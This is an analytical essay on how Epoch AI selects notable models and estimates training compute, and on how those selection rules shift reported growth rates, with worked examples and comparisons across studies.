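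The search also makes it unclear how much compute the training took. Epoch AI's table lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. In OpenAI's 2018 chart, the figure is 300,000 times AlexNet's, or about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is some 200 times Epoch AI's figure. The two figures probably count different work. DeepMind trained the network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, and a network of that design needs about 102 billion operations per position, which comes to 6.5 × 10²⁰. That total leaves out the compute used to produce those positions, for which AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself and ran the search at every move.

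Whether the practice games count as training or data preparation depends on how training is defined. Counting them as training seems more sensible, because the program could not have learned without them. The choice also affects the trend line, since Sevilla and colleagues begin their series of unusually large training runs with AlphaGo.

The system surrounding a language model can be much more elaborate. In September 2026 OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem using AI agents, copies of a model that work on a task and exchange messages. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", giving infinite speeds. Reports differ on whether the model or the system solved the problem. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* and Scientific American both credit OpenAI's "model". Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar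 Prize* quotes the company's phrase "internal OpenAI system" and says around 10,000 agents worked largely on their own for 88 hours.

OpenAI also calls it a "multiagent system", and the organisation of the agents was part of the method. The company gave some groups versions of the problem that would lead to a proof and other groups versions that would lead to a disproof. For a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours were enough.

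In Epoch AI's terms, the entry would be the internal model behind the agents. Ten thousand copies of a model share the same parameters, so the parameter count would be the same as for a single copy. OpenAI did not announce that count. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, a second model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

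According to the same account, the Navier–Stokes work produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, a model that used 100 billion parameters at a time (a size chosen for illustration) would need 2.6 × 10²² FLOP to write that much, not counting anything the agents read. That is about 3 per cent of the compute Meta used to train Llama 2 70B. None of it is training compute. The 2024 guide had a field for the compute used to run a model, but it covered a single input, not an 88-hour effort by thousands of copies.

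## The tests of notability

A model in Epoch AI's database counts as notable if it passes at least one of six tests. Five cover citations, training cost, number of users, state-of-the-art performance and historical significance. Under the sixth, staff can add a model they judge to be as notable as those that pass the other five. DeepMind's program that learned to play Atari video games, from the paper *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, passes the tests for citations and state-of-the-art performance. Llama 2 70B has labels for citations, training cost, number of users and historical significance, but not for state-of-the-art performance.

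One pass is enough, so a gap in one test matters only if the other five share it.

### How the rules changed

In the first call for entries, Sevilla described the criteria as "not very well defined". He and Villalobos had focused on papers with more than 1,000 citations, systems that improved on their predecessors by more than 10 per cent on some metric, and systems of historical relevance, which he marked as subjective. They also aimed for one system per year from 2000 to 2020 in each main domain, so a modest system could presumably qualify if its domain had produced little else that year.

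The 10 per cent rule is ambiguous. If the best program classifies 90 per cent of images correctly, a 10 per cent improvement could mean raising that to 99 per cent, which is a huge advance, or cutting the errors from 10 per cent to 9, which is a small one. Once the best program reaches 95 per cent, no program can satisfy the first reading.

Sevilla and colleagues replaced the 10 per cent with an "important" advance in 2022 and added a test for deployment.

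| Version | Citations | Training cost | Use | State of the art | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call, Sevilla | Over 1,000 | No test | No test | Over 10% better than the previous system | Historical relevance |
| 2022, Sevilla and colleagues | Over 1,000 | No test | Deployed in a notable context | Important advance | Historical importance; authors' judgement from 2020 on |
| Early 2024, Epoch AI | Over 1,000 | No test | Significant use | Improvement on a recognised benchmark | Historical relevance |
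| 2026, Epoch AI | Over 5,000 | Over $1 million, or 1% of the costliest model if that is more | Over a million monthly users | Best model of its time for a task of genuine interest | Historical significance; staff discretion |

The cost test probably dates from 2024. The guide from early that year doesn't include it, but by October Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed high training costs among the grounds for notability.

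The rise from 1,000 to 5,000 citations is harder to date. Epoch AI still gives the threshold as 1,000 on the database's main page. That page is also inconsistent about cost, since one answer lists four tests that don't involve cost and another includes models that cost over a million dollars to develop. The changelog has entries from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, but none mentions the citation threshold or the cost rule.

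This omission matters because many models fall between the two thresholds. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a University of Calgary student's analysis of the database, reports citation counts for 1,270 models, with a median of 409 and a mean of 4,147. Malik describes figures like these as consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. A log-normal distribution with that median and mean would put about 430 of the models above 1,000 citations and about 155 above 5,000. The real counts won't fit the curve exactly, but the higher threshold probably excludes more than half of the models that pass the lower one.

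The notable list doesn't seem to have shrunk, though. Malik's copy of the data, from March 2026, had 932 models with at least one notability label, or 29 per cent of the total. By November Epoch AI had 1,128, or 30 per cent. Perhaps the threshold rose before March, old labels were kept, or new entries replaced any models that were removed. Many highly cited models would also have stayed on the list by passing another test. Anyone who needs a consistent rule can apply one to the 40 per cent of models that have a citation count.

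### Citations

The citation test is easy for outsiders to check. Epoch AI takes citation counts from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and fills gaps by hand from Google Scholar. In early 2024, an Epoch AI script updated the counts on the first day of every month.

The citation test picks out work that other researchers have found useful, including work by people with little money. On logarithmic scales, Malik found a correlation of −0.03 between a model's citations and its parameter count, and of 0.00 between citations and training compute. The test could still favour large models among papers of the same age, because older models tend to be smaller and have had longer to collect citations, which pushes the overall correlation down.

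A paper may also be widely cited for something other than the model in it. The small networks trained to demonstrate Adam and dropout are presumably in the database because so many researchers cite the papers for those training methods.

The biggest problem is delay. Llama 2's paper had 16,911 citations in the November 2026 version of the database, 40 months after its release, or about 420 a month. At a steady rate, it would have passed 1,000 citations in ten weeks and 5,000 in about a year. It probably took longer, because citations start slowly. A paper cited at a tenth of that rate would need two years to reach 1,000 and ten years to reach 5,000. After 40 months it would have about 1,700 citations, which is still four times Malik's median.

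A model without a paper gives researchers nothing to cite, however old the model is. This is true of SNARC and of commercial products that a company announces only in a blog post. The paper does not have to be peer reviewed, because researchers also cite preprints and technical reports.

New models therefore have to qualify mostly through the other tests, which are easier for companies to pass. University teams rarely have a million users or a few million dollars to spend on one training run, so for the first few years their models depend on state-of-the-art results or on somebody's judgement. This partly explains Stanford HAI's finding that industry produced nearly all the notable models of 2025. Industry's lead is surely real, but some academic models from 2025 will probably become notable once they have enough citations, which will take much longer now that the threshold has risen to 5,000.

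### Training cost

The threshold for training cost is $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. If C is the cost of that most expensive model, then

threshold = the larger of $1 million and C / 100.

When C is $40 million, 1 per cent of it is $400,000, so the threshold stays at $1 million. The threshold rises only when C passes $100 million.

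Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's estimates to chart the record cost over time. The record was under a million dollars a decade ago and is now in the hundreds of millions, about ten times what it was when GPT-4 came out in 2023. Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI* also draws on Epoch AI's data and reports that several models passed $100 million within the last year.

The highest training cost in Malik's copy of the database is $388 million, so the 1% threshold is $3.9 million. Epoch AI separately estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million, which would raise the threshold to $4.9 million.

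A moving threshold makes sense because a fixed one would let in more and more models as budgets grew. But it also makes every other model's status depend on the estimated cost of a single one, and companies are secretive about costs. Epoch AI calculated Grok 4's cost in two ways. It multiplied 246 million chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 an hour, and it separately spread the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and added the cost of electricity. Both methods gave $490 million, but their agreement doesn't confirm the number of chip-hours, which both used and which Epoch AI based largely on vague public statements by xAI. If the true number were half as large, the threshold would drop to about $2.5 million.

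The phrase "to date" could also mean either up to a model's release or up to now. Llama 2 70B has the label for training cost, and Epoch AI puts its cost at $1.10 million. A model with that cost would fail today but would have passed in July 2023, when the threshold was still $1 million and GPT-4 had cost some tens of millions, if Poleg's tenfold rise is right. Staff therefore seem to compare each model with the most expensive one at the time of its release, although they may just not have revised old labels. Comparison at release is the better rule, since otherwise models could lose their notability whenever somebody trained a more expensive one.

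Llama 2 70B passed the cost test by 10 per cent, which is much less than the uncertainty in the estimate. Its record is graded "Confident", but that grade allows the training compute estimate to be off by a factor of three. If the cost estimate is off by the same factor, the true cost could be anywhere from $0.4 million to $3.3 million.

The cost test is useful for commercial models that are too new to have many citations or that have no paper. However, a $10 million model would count as notable even if nobody wanted it. The test also favours large training runs almost by definition. Malik found a correlation of 0.93 between cost and training compute on logarithmic scales. This makes the test an awkward way to choose entries for a database that people use to measure the growth of training compute.

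Most models cost far too little to pass. The median cost in Malik's data is about $27,000, though only 224 models had an estimate. Even large-scale models often fall short. At Llama 2 70B's cost per operation, a model at the large-scale threshold of 10²³ FLOP would cost about $140,000 to train. Malik found only 157 of the 491 models in the large-scale file in the notable file as well. A much larger share of frontier models appeared in the notable file, but 14 of the 137 were still missing.

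The recorded cost is also much lower than the full cost of developing a model, because it leaves out salaries and the experiments that led up to the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. A laboratory that spent years and a large sum of money learning to train a model cheaply could therefore fail the test, because only the cost of the final run would count.

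### Use

A model passes the test for use if it has more than a million monthly active users. Epoch AI gives no rules for what counts as evidence of user numbers, although it gives detailed rules for benchmarks. The evidence will usually have to come from the company that runs the product.

Companies usually count the users of a product rather than the users of a model. A chatbot can switch models overnight, or send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. If the app has fifty million users, every model that handles a reasonable share of its traffic passes the test, including minor updates that few users would notice.

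The number of people who use a downloadable model is largely guesswork. Llama 2 70B is labeled as having significant use, but anyone who accepts Meta's terms can run it on their own machines, and nobody knows how many people use the services built on it. It very likely had a million users, but a less famous downloadable model could have as many without anyone being able to show it.

The test is quick to apply, and it includes models that matter to the public even if researchers find them uninteresting. It is almost useless for the first half of the database's period, because hardly any program could reach a million people a month before the internet. The 2022 version, "deployed in a notable context", was vaguer but arguably better for older systems, because it could include a program that only a few dozen specialists used for important decisions.

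### State of the art

The performance test involves the most work, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Staff need good reason to believe that the model was the best in existence at the time for a "task of genuine interest". The usual evidence is a record on a recognised benchmark. A benchmark is recognised if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- it has at least 100 citations;
- it has at least 10 submissions in total, from at least three research groups;
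- it has an associated publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue, with the benchmark as a key result.

The requirement of three groups stops a laboratory from creating a recognised benchmark by submitting ten of its own models. The third condition is much easier to meet. If a team publishes a new benchmark at a good conference, together with a model it trained for the task, the benchmark counts as recognised immediately, and the model holds the record because nobody else has tried. The only safeguard is that the task must be of genuine interest, which is a matter of judgement.

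The test no longer sets a minimum margin of improvement, and a record doesn't have to last. If six models in a row each improve the best score on a recognised benchmark by a tenth of a point, all six can qualify. The test is therefore easier to pass in fields where people compete on many benchmarks, such as language and vision, than in fields with few. A model can also count as notable for an improvement too small to distinguish from luck.

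Epoch AI allows exceptions when no benchmark result exists but other evidence is convincing. That evidence can be a comparison on a database that isn't a benchmark, a high-quality study of users' preferences, or a demonstration of what the model can do. Its example is GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting model. GraphCast's developers compared it with other weather models on a database of weather records that isn't a standalone benchmark, and Epoch AI accepts this as proof that it was the best. This seems right, because forecasters had good ways of comparing predictions with the actual weather long before machine learning researchers worked on forecasting, and a better model shouldn't be excluded for lack of a formal benchmark.

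The phrase "best existing model" doesn't specify whether a learned model must also beat hand-written programs. NeuroChess, for example, may have been among the best chess programs that learned, but the hand-written GNU Chess was stronger. If the comparison covers only learned models, a weak system can be state of the art in a field where learning works badly. Many early neural networks would fail a comparison with all programs and would have to qualify on historical significance instead.

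The test also misses models that perform almost as well as the leader but are far cheaper or smaller. For instance, Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The test doesn't count this result because matching another model's score does not set a record.

### Historical significance and staff discretion

The historical significance test covers models that marked a significant advance in AI without being the best at anything. Epoch AI accepts three kinds of evidence: citations in later notable models, discussion in reviews or textbooks, and any other unambiguous identification of the result as influential. SNARC qualifies under this test.

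Counting citations from papers on later notable models is a little circular, since a model can become notable because papers on notable models cite it. The test works reasonably well as long as those later models qualified in some other way. It can also identify important work that the ordinary citation test misses. A paper with 300 citations would fail the ordinary test badly, but it has a strong case under this one if ten of them come from papers on the most important systems of the following decade.

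The test's weakness is that it depends on what people have already written, so a system that nobody remembers can't pass, however original it was. Systems also get the label only after a delay, though it can be short for famous models. Llama 2 70B had the label within about three years of its release.

Staff discretion is for models that are as notable as the others but don't fit any category. Epoch AI's example is a model on the "Pareto frontier" of cost-efficiency for an important task, meaning no other model is both cheaper and better. OLMo 3.1 would be a natural candidate for this kind of exception.

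Some discretion is probably unavoidable, because there will always be new ways for a model to be important, but users can't see where staff have used it. Epoch AI lists five possible labels in the database's notability field, one for each of the other tests, and none for discretion. A model that staff added on their own judgement must either have one of those five labels, which would be misleading, or have no label, in which case it doesn't count as notable. A sixth label for discretion would solve this and let researchers check whether their results change when they leave those models out.

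### AlexNet and the start of the deep learning era

Many accounts credit AlexNet with starting the deep learning era, but that claim is disputed, which shows how hard historical significance is to judge. AlexNet qualifies for the database either way, because it easily passes the tests for citations and performance.

The usual case for 2012 is that AlexNet combined a large network, training on graphics chips (GPUs), and a wide-margin win over traditional methods in a contest that the whole field of computer vision followed. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2018 survey titled *The History Began from AlexNet*. They consider the question open to reasonable debate, but prefer 2010 because earlier systems had some or all of the same features.

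GPU training was well established by 2012. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard had explained in 2005 why GPUs would be useful for large models. A year later, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard used them to train convolutional networks, the same type of network as AlexNet. In 2009, Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained a network with 100 million parameters on GPUs.

The evidence on size and depth is more mixed. Dan Cireşan and his co-authors built a network in 2010 that matched AlexNet in depth. Sevilla and colleagues also list earlier models at least as large as AlexNet, but one of these, Viola and Jones's 2001 face detector, wasn't a neural network. It shows that AlexNet's size wasn't new in machine learning, but not that deep learning had already begun.

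Several neural networks had also outperformed their rivals before AlexNet did. Cireşan's group substantially improved on the best results for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 2010 and 2011. A network by Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues beat all its rivals in 2010 on a language task that used text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Before the ImageNet contest of September 2012, another of Cireşan's networks won a competition to recognise traffic signs against entrants who used traditional techniques.

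One argument for 2012 is that these tasks were narrower. Telling ten digits apart is much easier than sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers who doubted neural networks could accept the MNIST results without changing their minds about anything else, but AlexNet's result was much harder to dismiss.

The best evidence for an earlier date comes from speech recognition. Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton held a workshop on deep learning for speech in 2009, and argued that the field would need deep architectures to overcome its difficulties. By 2012, four leading speech laboratories had broadly agreed in a joint paper that deep learning would bring major advances. Sevilla and colleagues conclude that this became the dominant view in the field between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet's success. This shift matters more than any single result, because an era begins when many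 researchers change what they do. It supports a date before AlexNet but doesn't single out 2010, and it covers only speech recognition. Computer vision may well have changed later.

Schmidhuber's argument is about priority. He credits inventors and popularisers separately, so AlexNet's developers get credit for convincing people, and Cireşan's group gets credit for showing that deep networks on GPUs could win competitions. Schmidhuber has a personal stake, since he co-authored Cireşan's papers, but the group's wins did come before AlexNet's.

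The rule doesn't give the era a starting date, however, because each part of the method has its own inventor and year, some long before 2010. Applied consistently, it also credits the training of convolutional networks on GPUs to the researchers who did it in 2006 rather than to Cireşan's group. Priority is a good way to settle who deserves credit, but it can't show when a field changed direction, which depends on when other people took up the idea.

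Epoch AI's test for historical significance favours the popular version of an idea over the first one, because textbooks and later papers mostly cite the work that people noticed. The other tests can make up for this bias. Cireşan's digit recogniser, for example, can qualify through its record on MNIST, so a database can include both it and AlexNet without anyone deciding which mattered more.

A researcher dividing a chart into eras has to choose a year, but in this case the choice makes little difference. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute in the deep learning era doubled every 5.6 months if the era began in 2010 and every 5.7 months if it began in 2012. For the period before, the doubling time was 21.3 months with the 2010 date and 19.6 months with the 2012 date.

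## How the choice of systems changes the trend

Two researchers can look up every figure correctly and still report very different growth rates if they include different systems. A made-up field with nine systems shows how this can happen.

### Nine made-up systems

In a hypothetical field, one ordinary system comes out each year from year 0 to year 5, with sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. In years 3, 4 and 5, a rich company also releases a flagship 100 times larger than that year's ordinary system, with sizes of 800, 1,600 and 3,200. The ordinary systems and the flagships both double in size every 12 months, and nothing in the field grows faster.

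Base-2 logarithms are the most convenient here, because a rise of 1 is then one doubling. The ordinary systems sit at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A factor of 100 is 6.64 doublings, which puts the flagships at 9.64, 10.64 and 11.64. The line with the smallest squared errors has the slope

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²,

where t is the year, y is the logarithm of the size, and t̄ and ȳ are their averages. Dividing 12 by the slope gives the doubling time in months.

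| Systems on the chart | Number | Top of the fraction | Bottom | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary systems | 6 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 1.00 | 12 months |
| All systems | 9 | 43.9 | 24 | 1.83 | 6.6 months |
| Largest system of each year | 6 | 47.4 | 17.5 | 2.71 | 4.4 months |
| All systems from years 3 to 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 12 months |

The flagships appear only at the right-hand end of the chart, so they tilt the trend line upwards and make a single jump in year 3 look like steady growth. Starting the chart in year 3 removes this effect entirely.

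The 4.4-month doubling time is a fair summary of how fast the record rose between years 0 and 5, but it is a poor forecast. If both kinds of system keep doubling every 12 months until year 10, the same fit to each year's largest system gives a doubling time of 7.0 months. This could be mistaken for a slowdown, even though the pattern of growth had not changed since year 3.

### Three studies of the same decade

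Something similar seems to have happened with training compute. Across the 15 systems in OpenAI's analysis, it doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew roughly tenfold each year. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this growth would stop soon.

In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven later models to the data and argued that the trend in training compute had already stopped. The model with the most training compute in 2020, GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much as the 2017 leader, AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues summarise Lyzhov's result as a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, compared with their own estimate of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022.

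Over five years, a quantity that doubles every 3.4 months grows by a factor of about 200,000. With a doubling time of 5.7 months the factor is about 1,500, and with two years it is less than 6. Others built on these numbers. Lohn and Musser (2022), for example, projected training costs from the 3.4-month figure and concluded that such growth was unsustainable.

The three studies disagree about the recent data, but the two that cover the period before 2012 agree fairly well about it. OpenAI's later addendum found a doubling time of about two years, and Sevilla and colleagues found 21.3 months for the years before 2010.

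Sample size explains little of the difference. Sevilla and colleagues restricted their larger dataset to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to the game-playing program AlphaZero in December 2017. (Their text dates AlphaZero to December 2018, but their table has the right year.) This left 31 systems, about twice as many as OpenAI had, with a doubling time of 3.7 months. The 95 per cent interval, 2.8 to 6.2 months, includes both OpenAI's 3.4 and the 5.7 for the longer period.

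Sevilla and colleagues suggest two interpretations. A single trend may have slowed after 2017. Or a separate trend of large-scale models may have begun in late 2015 with AlphaGo, in which case OpenAI combined two groups in one trend, much as the fit to all nine made-up systems did. They prefer the second interpretation, partly because they think a few companies suddenly became willing to spend far more. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, a 2019 program that played the video game StarCraft II.

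They also argue that either the choice of period or the separation of large-scale models is enough to explain the disagreement with OpenAI. Their table supports this for the period but not really for the separation. Removing the large-scale models from OpenAI's period raises the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, less than halfway to 5.7. Over the whole period from 2012 to 2022, the doubling time is 5.7 months with or without them.

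The table also shows a doubling time of 3.7 months before AlphaZero and 4.5 months after it, but 5.7 months for the two periods together. The early trend line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, and the later one starts in the same month at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. This drop makes a single line through the decade flatter than either of the two. The large AlphaGo programs explain part of the drop, since they came at the end of the early period. But a fivefold drop remains without the large-scale models, so the ordinary scatter of systems around the break matters too. A five-year trend is evidently quite sensitive to which systems came out in its first and last years.

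Lyzhov's comparison depends even more on single systems, and the apparent halt in growth depends heavily on one Go program, AlphaGo Zero. It is an awkward starting point because most of its compute went into practice games. For that reason, Epoch AI later treated it and its sister program AlphaGo Master as outliers when measuring growth at the frontier. Without the AlphaGo programs, the leader before 2018 might be Google's 2016 translation system, which OpenAI put at 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 used about 43 times as much, which implies a doubling roughly every eight months.

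### The Z-score rule

To separate large-scale from regular-scale models, Sevilla and colleagues used a Z-score, which measures how unusual a value is compared with its neighbours. For a system with training compute C,

Z = (log C − m) / s,

where m is the average of log C among systems published around the same time, and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter. (The paper gives the window as 1.5 years either side in one place and two years in another.) From 2016 on, a system with a Z of at least 0.76 counted as large-scale. Systems below −2, often from new areas such as poker or hide-and-seek, used so little compute that Sevilla and colleagues left them out altogether.

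In the made-up field, the rule separates the three flagships from all the ordinary systems. With a two-year window, the flagships score between about 1.0 and 1.3, and every ordinary system scores below zero.

Real systems don't divide so neatly into two groups, and the rule would classify some models as "large-scale" even if there were only one group. If log C followed a bell curve, about 22 per cent of systems would score above 0.76. In the data for 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues classed 19 of 79 systems as large-scale, or 24 per cent. The rule therefore provides no evidence for the split, although two groups could produce the same share.

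Sevilla and colleagues chose the threshold by inspecting the chart rather than deriving it from theory. They decided which systems belonged to the large-scale group, then picked a number that selected them. They acknowledge this and list 13 models, including Megatron-LM and the image generator DALL-E, that could reasonably go on either side of the threshold.

Lowering the cutoff for large-scale models from 0.76 to 0.54 increased their number from 20 to 32 and their doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The doubling time for regular-scale models rose from 6.0 to 6.7 months. These changes are small, so the growth rates don't depend much on the cutoff. But one can cut any continuous spread of systems at several heights and get similar slopes, so this check provides little evidence about whether large-scale models are a separate category.

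Selecting only record-setters, the systems that used more compute than any before them, requires no threshold, but one extreme system can keep many later ones from qualifying. AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as anything earlier in the dataset, and AlphaGo Zero doubled that in October. When Sevilla and colleagues removed these two programs, the number of record-setters after 2016 rose from seven to nine, because models that had used less compute than AlphaGo Zero now counted. The doubling time fell from 8.5 to 7.5 months, and the trend line fitted the data much better.

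When the paper came out, a commenter in an online discussion called the large-scale distinction suspicious. They thought the paper had just given a different label to a handful of the most expensive models each year, and asked why models such as Turing-NLG and Switch Transformer weren't among them. The commenter wrote that the same analysis with a slightly different sample of papers could lead to "wildly divergent conclusions".

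A member of the team replied that nobody could cover every milestone, and that some models were missing because their papers gave too little detail or because the team hadn't got to them yet. The team had tried leaving out different papers, and its conclusions hadn't changed significantly. It conceded that suspicion about its selection of large-scale models was reasonable, and described that selection as "half intuition and half convenience". It still believed that companies had abruptly raised their budgets around 2016.

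The commenter was probably right about the label but wrong about the overall growth rate. OpenAI's 15 systems and the 31 from the larger dataset gave nearly the same growth rate for the same years. Changing the period or the kind of system does lead to different conclusions, but that is a much bigger change than swapping a few papers.

### Which way the biases push

Selection bias is a distortion caused by how the cases were chosen. It distorts a growth rate when the bias grows or shrinks over the period. If a list leaves out the smaller half of all systems every year, the trend line will be too high, but its slope will be about right as long as the spread of sizes stays the same.

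Sevilla and colleagues say their dataset leans towards academic publications, papers in English, and large, recent models. The academic bias probably makes recent growth look slower than it was, since companies train the largest models and often don't publish the details. Sevilla and colleagues mention undisclosed models as one possible reason the large-scale trend seemed to rise so slowly, along with the 2020 to 2022 chip shortage, limited budgets, and the difficulty of spreading one training run over many chips.

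They expect the bias toward English-language sources to matter little, because most research is published in English. If it does matter, it probably shifts the trend in the same direction, since Rahman and colleagues later found many large Chinese models by searching in Chinese.

Obscure papers from the 2000s are easier to find than obscure papers from the 1960s, so a bigger dataset would gain small systems mainly near the end of the pre-2010 period. That would flatten the trend line for that period, and Sevilla and colleagues expect the doubling time to become slightly longer. Their dataset had only 19 systems from before 2010.

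For large models, they say that a higher share makes the estimated doubling time longer. Their own tables show that it depends on the years:

| Period | All models | Without large-scale models | Effect of including them |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | Faster growth |
| 2016 to 2022 | 6.7 months | 5.9 months | Slower growth |
| 2010 to 2022 | 5.6 months | 5.6 months | None |

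In the period ending in 2017, the AlphaGo programs are at the right-hand end of the chart and make the trend line steeper, as the flagships do in the made-up field. In the period starting in 2016, they are near the left-hand end and make the line flatter. Between 2010 and 2022, the effects roughly cancel. Whether a preference for large models exaggerates or hides growth therefore depends on the dates.

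The trend also depends on the mix of subjects. Between 2009 and 2022, compute doubled every 4.8 months for language systems and every 6.0 months for vision systems. Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend for the 13 game-playing systems, and the uncertainty interval was wide enough that compute for games might have been shrinking.

The published confidence intervals don't cover most of these problems. Sevilla and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, drawing 1,000 new samples at random from the original list and fitting a line to each. They also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two. The intervals therefore show how much the result depends on particular entries and on errors in the estimates. They don't show how it would change if missing systems were added, because the new samples contain only systems already on the list.

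### Growth at the frontier

Changing the selection rule had a large effect on the estimated growth rate of training compute, much larger than the effect of tripling the data. In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the 2022 analysis with 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98, and found that compute had grown 4.1-fold a year rather than 4.4-fold.

| Systems selected | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
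|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Large-scale models under the old Z-score rule | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7× | 6.4 months |
| Top 10 by compute at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Top 10, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Top 10, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
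| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI replaced the Z-score rule with the top 10, partly because the old rule was sensitive to models with little compute. Adding small models to the database lowers the average m, which can push a middling model over the threshold. Small models don't affect which models are in the top 10. The exact cutoff matters little, because growth since 2010 stays between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year for any cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20.

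The 9.5-fold growth of language models mostly reflects catching up. They started well below the largest systems in other fields and reached the frontier around 2020, after which the top ones grew about fivefold a year. Extrapolating the 9.5-fold growth would be the same mistake as extrapolating the 4.4 months in the made-up field. An even narrower selection, OpenAI's flagship GPT models, gives 10.9-fold growth, but that estimate is based on only five models and has an interval from 4.0 to 62.6.

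GPT-4 offers a rough test of these rates. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 (May 2020) used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in training and that GPT-4 (March 2023) used 2 × 10²⁵. Starting from GPT-3, OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time gives 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for March 2023, about 14 times the estimate for GPT-4, while a two-year doubling time gives 8 × 10²³, about 1/25 of it. The 5.7-month doubling time from Sevilla and colleagues gives 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is very close, although they had the advantage of data up to February 2022.

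In the data from before GPT-3, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Those rates predict about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. The first prediction is too low and the second too high, each by a factor of about three. The figure for GPT-4 is itself an estimate based on second-hand reports, so this test is only suggestive. Google's Gemini Ultra gives some further support for moderate growth. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, between the 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ that fourfold and fivefold annual growth from GPT-3 would predict.

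More recent estimates from Epoch AI fall in the same range. It estimates that compute has grown 4.4-fold a year for AI models since 2010 and fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six for the latter. The frontier trend is based on the top 5 models, whose compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 in total.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the top 10 models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and breaks this growth into three factors. The number of chips per training run grew 1.7-fold a year, the length of the run 1.5-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Their product is somewhat less than 4.2 because not every model has a figure for all three. The overall growth rate is again similar for the top 5, 10 or 15.

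Training runs have grown about 1.4-fold longer each year since 2020, but they can't keep growing at that rate. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and frontier models would reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, a doubling time of 6.5 months. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

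Secrecy makes the latest part of the trend hard to interpret. In mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, and another year of fivefold growth would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth may have slowed, but it seems more likely that the companies with the largest runs no longer disclose enough for an estimate. The bias towards published work now affects frontier models too.

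### Counting notable models by country

Selection also affects simple counts. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the opening chapter of its annual AI survey, originally listed 50 notable models from 2025 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea when the survey launched in April 2026. Stanford HAI's revised *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 59, 35 and 8, and the chapter's web page now also gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China.

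Both sets of figures are genuine. The revision used a copy of Epoch AI's database from 22 April 2026 instead of 12 February, and Epoch AI kept adding models from 2025 between those dates.

New models can't be the whole explanation, though. The American count rose by nine, while the worldwide total rose by only seven, from 95 to 102. The American companies in Stanford HAI's chart of leading organisations gained five models, two at Google and one each at OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia. Most likely, Epoch AI also filled in or changed the country of some models already in the database. A model counts for every country where at least one of its authors has an affiliation, so one model can add to several totals. The country figures in the revised chart add up to 107, five more than the number of models.

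The revision hardly affects the comparison between the two leading countries, as the United States has about 1.7 times as many models as China in both versions. But the launch version showed a small fall from 2024, while the revised version shows a small rise, because the total for 2024 is still 98. The revised report still says that developers released fewer notable models than the year before, and that releases fell in every major region. Stanford HAI seems to have updated the charts but not those sentences.

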